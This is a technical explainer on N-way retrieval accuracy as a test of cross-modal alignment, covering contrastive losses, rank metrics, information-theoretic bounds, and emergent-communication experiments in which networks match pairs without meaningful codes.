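# N-way retrieval accuracy as a test of cross-modal alignment

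## How an N-way retrieval test works

N-way retrieval accuracy measures how well two neural networks that process different kinds of data, such as images and text, match items that belong together. A tester takes one item as the query, say a photograph, and compares it with N candidates of the other kind, say captions, one of which belongs to the photograph. The accuracy is the share of queries for which the networks score the right candidate above the other N − 1. Researchers use the measure on image search systems, video models, and systems that try to identify what a person was looking at from a brain recording. They often take a high score as evidence of cross-modal alignment, which loosely means that the two networks represent the same content in the same way. How well the score supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how the networks were trained and which candidates the tester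 chose.

### Two encoders and one space

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector called the input's embedding. Two encoders can share one space if their embeddings have the same length. *SCOUT* (Traoré, Couturier and Hervet, 2026), for example, places photographs of people and written descriptions of them in a single space of 768 dimensions. The encoders must also be trained to bring matching embeddings together, because an untrained image encoder and an untrained text encoder would give a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" embeddings that point in unrelated directions.

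The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The comparison takes little compute. The gallery is the set of candidates from which the match must come. Traoré and colleagues encode their gallery of 36,773 photographs only once, which takes about a minute. Each written query then needs one pass through the text encoder and 36,773 dot products, which take milliseconds.

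The best-known pair of encoders is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, which they attributed to the variety of things people write next to a picture. They then tried the easier task of predicting which whole caption belongs to which image. Switching their simplest baseline to this task made it four times as efficient at learning to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The easier task also requires less information in an embedding, which needs only what distinguishes a caption from the other candidates and can omit the rest of what the caption says.

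### The contrastive loss

This kind of training is contrastive. At each step the trainer draws a batch of B image-caption pairs, encodes every image and caption, and computes all B × B similarities. B of these belong to real pairs and the other B² − B to mismatches. The trainer then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarities of the real pairs and lower those of the mismatches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion mismatches per step.

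The loss function behind this is InfoNCE. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_i$ for the embedding of caption $i$, and $s$ for cosine similarity, the two-way version that Traoré and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

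The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that increases the differences between scores. Traoré and colleagues fix it at 0.07, while Radford and colleagues start at the same value and adjust it during training.

Each fraction is a softmax, which turns B scores into B probabilities that sum to one. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to caption $i$, given image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to image $i$, given caption $i$, out of all the images. The loss approaches zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to the right partner every time, and it equals log B when the model spreads its probability evenly. InfoNCE is therefore the loss of an ordinary classifier with B classes, except that the classes change with every batch. The other B − 1 pairs supply the wrong answers, so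 nobody has to write them.

This saves a great deal of work, but *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that one of the supposed wrong answers is more likely to fit the query too when the batch is larger or its subject is narrower. Such an unlabelled match counts against the model during training and can count against it again in the test.

The interpretation of the loss as classification goes back to the paper that named it, *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). The paper places one sample that belongs to a given context among N − 1 random ones and describes the loss as the cross-entropy of identifying the right one. It also derives from the loss a lower bound on the information that the context and the sample share. In their speech experiments, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals plotted how often the true continuation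 scored higher than the random ones, which is a small retrieval test.

### The test repeats the training task

An N-way retrieval test repeats the contrastive training task on held-out pairs. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP "pre-trains for the task of image-text retrieval", and they present its retrieval results as a sanity check. The test differs from training in three small ways. It counts only whether the correct candidate scores highest, while the loss also depends on how far its score is above the others. Temperature doesn't affect the result, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. N can also differ from the batch size. CLIP trained with 32,768 candidates per query and was tested on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, while Traoré and colleagues trained with 128 candidates per query and tested with 36,773.

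A high score shows that training worked and carried over to new pairs, but on its own it is not independent evidence about what the encoders learned that produced the score.

Contrastive training can improve a model's retrieval accuracy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, collected 1,000 social-media videos whose joke or point is implicit, had annotators explain what each one implies, and tested whether a model's embeddings could match the videos to the explanations. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a generative model, ranked a correct video first for 18.2% of the explanations, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. LCO-Omni-7B, made from the same model by contrastive training, reached 83.5%. Wang and colleagues infer that the generative model already held much of the relevant information, in a form that nearest-neighbour search could not use.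 If they are right, a low score does not show that a model lacks the information.

### Scores, ranks and chance

To score a test on M pairs, the tester fills in a score matrix S, in which the entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The labelled matches lie on the diagonal. Every other candidate in a row or column is a distractor for that query. The rank of the match for image $i$, in the form that *MonoIR-RS* (2026) gives for infrared satellite images and their descriptions, is one plus the number of distractors that score higher:

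$$r_i = 1 + \#\{\,j \neq i : S_{ij} > S_{ii}\,\}$$

N-way accuracy is the share of queries with rank 1. Recall@K is the share with rank K or better, so accuracy equals Recall@1 when each query has one match. The median rank is the middle value of all the ranks; *DREAM* (2026) notes that it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean rank, which a few queries with very poor ranks can inflate. Because the rank formula counts only distractors that score strictly higher than the match, the match ranks above any distractors it ties with. An encoder pair that gave every input the same vector would therefore get a perfect score, so evaluation code has to break ties some other way.

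Ranking the entries in each row of the matrix, with images as queries, tests image-to-text retrieval, and ranking the entries in each column tests text-to-image retrieval. Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, tested both directions on photographs with five human-written captions each, and reported Recall@K and median rank. Their training loss also pushed matched pairs above mismatched ones, but with a fixed margin instead of a softmax. The test splits they popularised, from MS-COCO and the smaller Flickr30k, are still standard for CLIP-style models, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). On Flickr30k, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.0% of images and the correct image first for 68.7% of captions. Part of that gap probably arises because each image has five correct captions, while each caption has only one correct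 image.

Chance is the score of a random ordering. With one right answer per query, it is 1/N for accuracy and K/N for Recall@K, up to a maximum of 1. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) gives chance accuracy as 1.67% for a gallery of 60 stimuli, 0.40% for 250 and 0.10% for 980. An accuracy of 10% would therefore be six times chance with 60 stimuli and nearly a hundred times chance with 980. Chance is harder to calculate when a query has several right answers. *Deep Multimodal Image-Text Embeddings for Automatic Cross-Media Retrieval* (2020) lists a random ranker on MS-COCO with a Recall@1 of 0.1% in both directions, but a median rank of 500 when retrieving images and 631 when retrieving sentences. Those figures fit a gallery of 1,000 images with five captions each. A caption has one right image, which on average is halfway down the list, while an image has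 five right captions among 5,000, and the highest ranked of the five usually appears well before halfway.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set has four image-caption pairs. Each number below is an invented cosine similarity between the image in that row and the caption in that column.

| Image | "dog on beach" | "dog on grass" | "red bus" | "bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog on beach | .31 | .33 | .12 | .08 |
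| 2. Dog on grass | .27 | .34 | .10 | .09 |
| 3. Red bus | .11 | .09 | .30 | .14 |
| 4. Bowl of soup | .07 | .10 | .13 | .29 |

With the images as queries, images 2, 3 and 4 each score highest with their own caption. Image 1 scores higher with "dog on grass" (.33) than with its own caption, "dog on beach" (.31). Image-to-text accuracy is therefore 3/4, where chance is 1/4. The correct caption for image 1 ranks second, so Recall@2 is 4/4, and the median of the ranks 2, 1, 1 and 1 is 1. In a training batch with a temperature of 0.07, the softmax over the top row would give "dog on beach" a probability of .41 and "dog on grass" .55. This row would contribute more to the loss than any other.

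With the captions as queries, each of the four scores highest with its own image, so text-to-image accuracy is 4/4. "Dog on beach" scores .31 with its own photograph and .27 with the other dog, and "dog on grass" scores .34 with its own and .33 with the other. The same sixteen scores give a different image-to-text accuracy because the .31 is then compared with the .33 that the beach photograph scores with "dog on grass".

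A real system's results can differ far more between directions. In one clip that Wang and colleagues examined, someone admits to having type 1 diabetes and is told to press the I key. LCO-Omni-3B, a smaller model from the same family, ranked the written explanation 3rd when given the video, but ranked the video 320th out of 1,000 when given the explanation. The researchers suspect that the on-screen wordplay is distinctive while the explanation is ordinary prose that would fit many clips, but they note that a handful of cases cannot establish this.

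The table also shows how strict the measure is. Across the four images, the correct caption beats a distractor in 11 of 12 pairwise comparisons, but accuracy is only 75% because a query succeeds only if its match beats every distractor. A similarity score also doesn't mean much by itself, since the mismatched pair at .33 scores higher than three of the four true pairs.

Removing the caption "dog on grass" from the gallery leaves .31, .12 and .08 in the top row, so image 1 is matched correctly. Image 2 no longer has a matching caption, so it is excluded as a query, and accuracy over the remaining three images is 3/3. The accuracy changed even though the vectors did not, because the score depends on both the encoders and the gallery. It tends to fall as a tester adds distractors.

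### What would count as meaning

Testing whether a shared space captures what items mean requires a checkable definition of meaning. An item's semantic content is what it depicts or says, which stays the same under paraphrase or a change of example and differs when the meaning differs. In the worked example, "a dog by the sea" and a photograph of another dog on another beach should both behave almost exactly as "dog on beach" does, while "dog on grass" should behave differently. The definition doesn't specify how fine the distinctions must be. The error in the top row hardly matters if an embedding only needs to separate dogs from buses, but it matters a lot for a search engine that has to find beaches.

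The four-item test checks neither half of this definition. Encoders that registered only the main colour that goes with each item (sand, green, red and the orange of the soup) could match all four pairs perfectly, but they would fail on a black dog on a grey beach or confuse the bus with a tomato. A feature that identifies the match without carrying the content the test is meant to measure is a shortcut.

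A retrieval score shows whether the encoders can pick out the match, but not which features of the items they use or whether those features carry meaning. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied two networks that play a guessing game, in which one network sends a symbol and the other must choose which of two pictures it stands for. Earlier work had established that such networks can learn to win. Bouchacourt and Baroni asked which input features the winning networks rely on, and whether their internal representations are related to the concepts in the pictures.

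Researchers hold roughly three views on how well retrieval accuracy measures alignment. Some take a high score as good evidence of alignment, because an item can be matched to its partner among many candidates only if the two embeddings share information about it. Others hold that encoders can match pairs, even very reliably, on features that have little to do with what the items mean. A third group instead asks whether an item has the same neighbours in both embedding spaces. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave*, using galleries of up to 15 million image-text pairs.

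## The case for retrieval accuracy as a measure of alignment

One argument for treating a high score as good evidence of alignment comes from information theory. The InfoNCE bound and Fano's inequality give lower bounds on how much information the two sets of embeddings must share to reach a given score, and neither depends on the encoders' design or training.

### Mutual information and the contrastive loss

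Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$ that come from a population of pairs, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $y$ as a pair, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is the probability of drawing them in two separate draws. If images and captions are unrelated, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero. Base-2 logarithms give mutual information in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

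The InfoNCE loss sets a minimum on this quantity, as van den Oord and colleagues showed. With $\mathcal{L}_N$ for the average loss over galleries of N candidates,

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$$

One way to derive this goes through the position of the true match. Suppose a tester draws an image and its caption, draws N − 1 more captions independently from the same population, and shuffles all N into a gallery $G$. The true caption lands at position $d$. Before anyone looks at the image, $d$ could be any of N positions, an uncertainty of log N. The rest is a chain of four steps:

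$$\log N-\mathcal{L}_N\;\le\;I(d;x,G)\;=\;I(d;x\mid G)\;\le\;I(x;d,G)\;=\;I(X;Y)$$

The first step holds because the loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the right position. This average cannot be lower than the uncertainty about $d$ that remains once the image and the gallery are known. The second holds because, without the image, the true caption looks like any other draw, so the gallery alone gives no information about $d$. The third holds because $x$ always shares at least as much information with $d$ and $G$ together as with $d$ once $G$ is known. The last holds because the position and the gallery are related to the image only through the caption at position $d$.

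At a temperature of 0.07, the image-to-text loss in the four-item example is 0.59 bits. Since log₂ 4 is 2 bits, images and captions would share at least 1.41 bits of information if those four rows were typical of a larger population. This bound applies to both the embeddings and the original photographs and captions, because a network that computes an embedding from a photograph alone cannot add information about the caption.

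The loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot rise above log N. This limits it to 15 bits for CLIP's batches of 32,768 and 7 bits for Traoré and colleagues' batches of 128, however much information a photograph and its description share. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, showed that the ceiling also hampers training. Once a strong model reaches it, the differences between scores that should guide further learning are lost to rounding error.

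### From accuracy to bits

Most papers report an accuracy and not a loss, and Fano's inequality converts the accuracy into information. Let ε be the share of queries that the encoders get wrong among N equally likely candidates. Someone who knows only the encoders' answer doesn't know whether it is right, which is an uncertainty of $h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$. If it is wrong, the match is one of the other N − 1 candidates, which adds at most log(N − 1). Subtracting both from the original log N leaves the exact form that *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses to estimate how much information a language model draws on when it picks from a fixed set of answers:

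$$I\;\ge\;\log N-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log(N-1)$$

For 90% accuracy among 100 candidates, subtracting h(0.1), which is 0.47 bits, and a tenth of log₂ 99, which is 0.66 bits, from log₂ 100, which is 6.64 bits, shows that the answer carries at least 5.5 bits about which candidate is the match. This lower bound falls to 2.3 bits at 50% accuracy, 0.2 bits at 10% and zero at chance. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a looser version of the bound, which is about 5.0 bits at 90% accuracy.

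The true figure is usually higher, because Fano's bound is exact only if every wrong candidate is an equally likely mistake and every answer is equally reliable, which is seldom true in retrieval. In the four-item example, the photograph of a dog on a beach was matched to the other dog, not to the soup, so even the wrong answer narrowed the match to dogs. Because accuracy ignores margins, Fano's inequality gives only 0.79 bits from that example's 75% accuracy, while the loss gives 1.41.

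Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, studied this shortfall for scientists who identify a stimulus from a brain recording. In their simulations with 20 classes and up to 4 nats of true information, the Fano estimate levelled off near 3 nats, the natural logarithm of 20. They proposed a formula without that ceiling, which assumes that the two signals have very many dimensions and share little information relative to their size. For 90% accuracy among 100 candidates, it would give about 11 bits, twice the 5.5 bits that the Fano estimate gives without these assumptions. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to check.

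The 5.5 bits are information about which of these 100 candidates is the match. If the tester drew the distractors independently from the population, the steps above apply, and the 5.5 bits also count towards the information that images and captions share in general. If the tester hand-picked the distractors, the figure describes only that gallery.

### Why the pairs must be new

A large network could score perfectly on its training pairs by storing them in a table matching photographs to captions, but the table would have no entry for a new photograph. On 200 held-out pairs, such a network would get about one query right by luck, so an accuracy far above 0.5% must come from something the new pairs share with the old ones. Zheng and Benjamini split their data for the same reason, since a classifier's error rate on its own training data is badly biased.

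Testing on held-out pairs rules out only memorisation of the training pairs. New photographs from the same collection usually share its subjects and captioning habits, so any feature that correlates with the correct match throughout the collection will work on them too.

### How researchers use the score now

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, avoided the overlap between CLIP's training task and its test by aligning models that had not been trained to match. They used two DINOv2 models, trained on images without text, and two OpenLLaMA language models, trained on text alone. They ran 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO through the models and used 800 of the pairs to map the four sets of embeddings into one space.

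The procedure starts from the average of the four sets. For each model it finds the rotation or reflection that brings the embeddings closest to that average, then it recomputes the average from the rotated embeddings, and it repeats both steps until the average stops moving. A rotation leaves every distance within a model unchanged, so the procedure can turn a model's arrangement of items but cannot rearrange them. A rotation in thousands of dimensions still has millions of adjustable numbers, and a close fit to the 800 pairs would prove little. The evidence is the retrieval accuracy on the other 200:

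| Query and gallery | Measure | Separately trained models | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to image | Recall@1 | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| | Recall@5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| | Recall@10 | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Image to caption | Recall@1 | 41.5% | 58.0% |
| | Recall@5 | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| | Recall@10 | 93.5% | 99.0% |

The 1.5-point lead over CLIP in the first row is a difference of three queries out of 200 and is not meaningful. CLIP's 16.5-point lead in the other direction is a difference of 33 queries and is probably real. But even the lowest top-1 accuracy, 41.5%, implies at least 2.2 bits of information about the match, and that information cannot have come from contrastive training.

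Saha and colleagues also compared the similarities with experts' ratings of how well 5,822 captions fit an image. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.54 for the joined models and 0.57 for CLIP. This is better evidence that the similarities reflect meaning than the retrieval score is, because the ratings distinguish degrees of fit, while retrieval answers are scored only as right or wrong. In a separate check on image models, the researchers left a whole category out of the fitting data. The models' agreement scores for images in that category then bore little relation to the scores they got with the category included. The common space may therefore cover only the kinds of things that the fitting pairs contained.

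The 800 pairs matter a good deal. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned vision and language models without any pairs by clustering each model's embeddings and matching the two sets of clusters by their layout. Averaged over 21 combinations of models on MS-COCO, 15.4% of candidates lay closer to a query than its true match did, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP. In a gallery of 1,000, about 154 candidates would rank ahead of the true match. This accuracy is enough to sort photographs into broad classes some of the time (47.4% accuracy on a ten-class image set) but far too low to find a particular caption.

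Some papers use retrieval accuracy to compare models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) connects each of 72 pairs of vision and text models with a small trained adapter and uses image-to-text Recall@1 to measure how well the two models align.

*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses retrieval accuracy to test whether training a language model on pictures as well as text makes it represent plain text more visually. The researchers generated 12,000 short programs, each of which draws up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, and paired every program with its picture. They encoded each picture with DINOv2 and each program as the average of the language model's activations at a given layer. They then trained a linear projection for each side with the InfoNCE loss on 9,600 pairs. In held-out batches of 256, they measured how often a program could be matched to its picture and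 a picture to its program, where chance is 0.4%. Because a linear projection can rotate, stretch or discard directions but cannot do much other computation, they interpreted the accuracy as a measure of structure the embeddings already shared.

The models with visual training scored about the same as the text-only models they came from, and both scored well above chance in the middle layers. Singh and colleagues ran the same probe on a language model with random weights as a control, because even an untrained network might encode a program's length, which reveals the number of shapes at four drawing commands per shape. The trained models scored higher than the control. The result also held with SigLIP, an image encoder that learned from captions, in place of DINOv2, and with MS-COCO photographs in place of drawn shapes.

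As a further check, Singh and colleagues trained a model to reproduce, from the program alone, the activations that the picture would have caused. Its probe accuracy rose, as it should if the probe detects visual structure, though they note that extra training on the same kind of data could also have raised it. Comparing models is the most reliable use of retrieval accuracy in this group of studies. Every model was tested with the same pictures, gallery size and fitting procedure, so differences between models could not come from the gallery.

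Wang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a single score in *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic I*. Their dataset contains 2,000 AI-generated artworks with prompts that human annotators corrected to fit the images. CLIP ranked the right image first for 43.07% of the prompts and in the top ten for 85.29%. Wang, Abdullah and colleagues write that the Recall@10 values reflect "robust semantic grounding". Recall@10 would be 0.5% by chance, so the prompts and images certainly share information. By a version of Fano's inequality for lists of ten, they share at least 5.9 of the 11 bits needed to single out one image among 2,000.

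But the figure doesn't show what information makes up the 5.9 bits. The prompts name the medium, region and atmosphere as well as the objects, and words such as "misty" and "cinematic" are among the most frequent. An encoder could therefore rule out many of the candidates from style alone. Wang, Abdullah and colleagues attribute the much lower Recall@1 to the many portraits with overlapping themes. If that is right, CLIP often found the theme but missed the individual picture, which is coarser grounding than the phrase suggests.

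### How much information a sample can prove

One objection to this approach is that nobody can measure large amounts of mutual information reliably. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) considered every method that computes a lower bound from $n$ sample pairs and whose bound is valid at least 99% of the time on any population. They proved that, given at least 50 samples, such a method returns at most $2 \ln n + 5$ nats at least 96% of the time, whatever the population.

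Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable (the uncertainty about its value), so the proof only needs to show that no method can certify a large entropy from a sample. McAllester and Stratos start with a population that has a very long list of possible items. They construct a second population by keeping the most probable items and spreading the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others, which gives it a small entropy. In a sample of n, the rare items almost never appear twice in either population, so the counts of repeated items look the same. A method that avoids overstating the second population's entropy must return a small number for it, and because the samples look alike, it also returns a small number for the original.

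The limit is well above the amounts of information that a retrieval test supports claims about. For 100 samples it is 14 nats, or about 20 bits, while Fano's inequality gives 5.5 bits for 90% accuracy among 100 candidates. Sampling error is a more practical worry. If the 90% came from only 100 queries, a cautious reader might subtract two standard errors, use 84% instead, and get 4.9 bits.

Under the theorem, however, a near-perfect score does not by itself show that encoders have captured nearly everything a photograph and its caption share. A perfect score on 5,000 candidates proves only that the two share at least 12.3 bits. If the true amount were 100 bits, the theorem implies that certifying it would take about 90 trillion pairs. Methods that assume more about the population, such as Zheng and Benjamini's, can give larger estimates, and McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator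 that lacks the guarantee.

### Equal information in unequal representations

The other objection is that the embeddings may share information that isn't useful. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained encoders to maximise a lower bound on the information shared by the two halves' embeddings. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the digit from the embedding of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels is about 85% accurate.

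The researchers first used encoders that are invertible by design. These lose no information, so the true mutual information is the same whatever the encoders' weights. The estimated bound and the digit classification accuracy still rose during training, so something other than the amount of information was improving. They then trained an invertible encoder to make the digits hard to classify. Classification accuracy on its output fell below accuracy on the raw pixels, while the mutual information stayed at its maximum.

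Tschannen and colleagues also varied the critic, the function that scores how well two embeddings go together. For one of the two bounds they studied, a small neural network as critic gave the tightest bound, but the resulting encoders barely improved on raw pixels. A simple bilinear critic, which multiplies the two embeddings through a single matrix, gave the loosest bound and the best digit accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained convolutional and plain networks as encoders until both reached the same value of the bound. The convolutional networks, which are built for images, produced clearly better embeddings, although both kinds reach about 94% accuracy when trained directly on digit labels.

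These results are strong evidence against mutual information as a training goal. They are weaker evidence against retrieval accuracy as a measure of alignment, because a high retrieval score requires more than mutual information. The test compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which has no trainable parameters, so information that only a further network could extract does not raise the score. An embedding with scrambled content would keep all its mutual information but would probably still fail the test. A high score therefore shows that two encoders share information in a form that cosine similarity can detect.

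Tschannen and colleagues found that the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the negatives are not drawn independently. The same caution applies when the tester selects the distractors in a retrieval gallery.

This reply does not resolve the difficulty raised by the matched-bound experiment. Two encoders can reach the same figure while encoding different information, and the figure does not show what either one encodes. For example, Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a speech recording, then fitted linear classifiers to its features. The classifiers identified the speaker, out of 251, 97.4% of the time and the speech sound, out of 41 types, 64.6% of the time. Either kind of information could help to match one stretch of a recording to the next. An accuracy of 90% among 100 recordings would imply the same 5.5 bits whether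 the encoders matched them by the words, the voice, or some arbitrary code produced by training.

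## The case that pairs can be matched without their meaning

Perfect retrieval from a gallery of 100 candidates requires only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of shared information. A 7-bit tag, which can label 128 items, would be enough if each pair had its own tag and both encoders could extract it. The tag could be an arbitrary serial number, so retrieval could be perfect even if the embeddings contained no information about what the photographs show.

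Random tags need more bits, because two pairs can draw the same tag. With 128 possible tags and ties broken by guessing, accuracy on 100 candidates would be about 70%. Thirteen random bits would raise it above 99%, and that is still far less information than a photograph or a sentence contains.

Testing on held-out pairs rules out memorised serial numbers, because the image encoder has to compute a new pair's tag from the pixels and the text encoder has to compute the same tag from the words. The case for matching without meaning therefore depends on which other features a photograph and its caption share. When both networks receive pictures, the paired inputs share far more of these features, and the clearest examples of meaningless codes come from that setting.

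### Why a meaningless code can be optimal

Researchers in emergent communication study the signals that networks develop when they have to solve a task together. Their standard task, the referential game, is a retrieval test in which a sender network turns a target picture into a message of discrete symbols, and a receiver network uses the message to pick the target out of a gallery.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, worked out which codes are best for this game when the tester draws the distractors independently. They assume a receiver that can compute any function. The best such receiver rules out every candidate to which the sender would have given a different message, and guesses among the rest. The average loss is then

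$$\sum_{m} p_m\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1+B_m)\right],\qquad B_m\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(d-1,\,p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of pictures that get message $m$, $d$ is the size of the gallery, and $B_m$ is the number of distractors that have the target's message. The formula depends on how often the sender uses each message, not on which pictures share a message. Its value is lowest when the sender uses all messages equally often. A sender that sorted pictures into 128 equal groups would therefore do equally well whether it sorted them at random or by subject. With a single distractor, it would win 99.6% of games either way.

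The result changes if the receiver has to reconstruct the picture. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two pictures with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random pictures. They prove that if the sender can produce at least one consistent code, every optimal code for reconstruction is consistent. They also prove that an optimal code for picking the target need not be consistent.

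In practice, the codes that networks learned for picking the target were not completely arbitrary. Ben Zion and colleagues trained networks on pictures of simple shapes and tested them with 41 candidates. Networks trained to pick the target found it 62.0% of the time, compared with 31.6% for networks trained to reconstruct it, whose answer was taken to be the candidate nearest to the reconstruction. But pictures that shared a message varied 48% less than a random grouping under reconstruction training, and only 18% less under training to pick the target. By this measure, the networks with the higher retrieval score had the less meaningful code. The measure uses distance between inputs to represent difference in meaning, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful for raw pixels.

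### Two networks that can communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that networks playing the simplest version of the game, which has two candidates, developed a code with little relation to meaning. Each round used two ImageNet photographs of different things, drawn from 463 concepts. A pretrained image classifier turned each photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The sender received both vectors, with the target first, and chose one of 100 symbols. The receiver got the symbol and the same two vectors in random order, and picked one of the vectors. If it picked the target, both networks received a reward, which was the only training signal.

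Bouchacourt and Baroni then compared how the two networks represented a set of held-out photographs. They computed the similarity of every pair of photographs for each network and for the classifier's vectors, and took the rank correlation between the resulting lists, which is 1 if two lists order the pairs in the same way. They expected the three lists to converge, because the classifier's vectors already reflect what kind of object a photograph shows.

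The sender and receiver became more like each other and less like the input. In the 96 of 100 training runs that succeeded, each had a correlation of 0.98 with the other but 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, the two networks were less alike (0.39) but closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Comparing either neighbours or scores would have made the successful pairs look almost perfectly aligned.

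On a standardised scale, the average similarity between photographs of the same concept fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the networks had only stopped registering differences within a concept, because the game never requires them to tell one dog from another. If they had, photographs of the same concept should have become more alike.

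Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. With no further training, the networks won 95% of games, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks could therefore use the symbols even when there was no object to refer to.

In a final test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, switching the target the second time, and the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They conclude that the sender compares the two inputs and signals the result, much as a person might say "the brighter one". This result alone is weak support, because a sender that labelled each input separately, using 100 symbols equally often, would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. Their remark that they saw the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols is better support, because a sender that labelled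 inputs separately with two symbols would give both inputs the same label about half the time, and could win at most about 75% of games.

The experiment has limited implications for models such as CLIP, because an image encoder embeds each photograph alone and cannot describe it relative to the other candidates. Choosing from a gallery of two also requires only one bit of information.

### Giving the two networks different pictures

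Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Baroni designed the game in earlier work, along with a version meant to force the networks to use concepts. The sender's target might be one beaver and the receiver's a different beaver, so a code based on the details of one photograph should fail. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated this version, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In the successful runs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.90, and their correlations with the input were 0.40 and 0.37. The best pair of networks won 83% of games on new photographs and 87% on noise.

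The 83% result shows some progress. Two photographs of different beavers share only what beaver photographs tend to have in common, so the code must have carried some information correlated with the concept. The 87% result shows that the networks could also succeed when there was no concept.

Networks that see different views of an object can also learn to match them by the easiest property the views share. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained networks on raw pixels of computer-generated scenes, each with one coloured object. When both networks received the same view and there was one distractor, they won 93% of games using 13 messages that had almost no relation to the object's colour, shape or position. When the object's position differed between the two networks' pictures, they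 settled on eight messages that mainly described colour. In a version with five colours and five shapes in equal numbers, they used five messages, one for each colour, and won 90% of games. A random distractor has the target's colour about one time in five, and a guess is then right half the time, so networks can win about 90% of games by communicating colour alone.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, ran the game at a scale closer to CLIP's. The gallery held 128 photographs, so chance accuracy was 0.8% and a perfect score needed seven bits. The sender received only the target and had 2,048 symbols to choose from. The researchers trained both networks from scratch on ImageNet. In half the runs, they randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each photograph separately for the sender and the receiver. They also varied whether the two networks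 shared one image encoder.

| Training | Image encoder | New photographs, known categories | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical copies | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered copies | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered copies | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The networks trained on identical copies scored higher on everything, including categories not seen in training, and did far better on noise. But a linear classifier that used their image features to name ImageNet objects was less than 5% accurate, compared with about 60% for the networks trained on altered copies. In the shared-encoder version, Dessì and colleagues found no significant relation between the symbols and the categories of the photographs. A code based on low-level pixel properties works on any picture, so it generalises better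 than a code for kinds of objects. Success on new pairs, or even on new kinds of pairs, is therefore not enough to show that a code has meaning.

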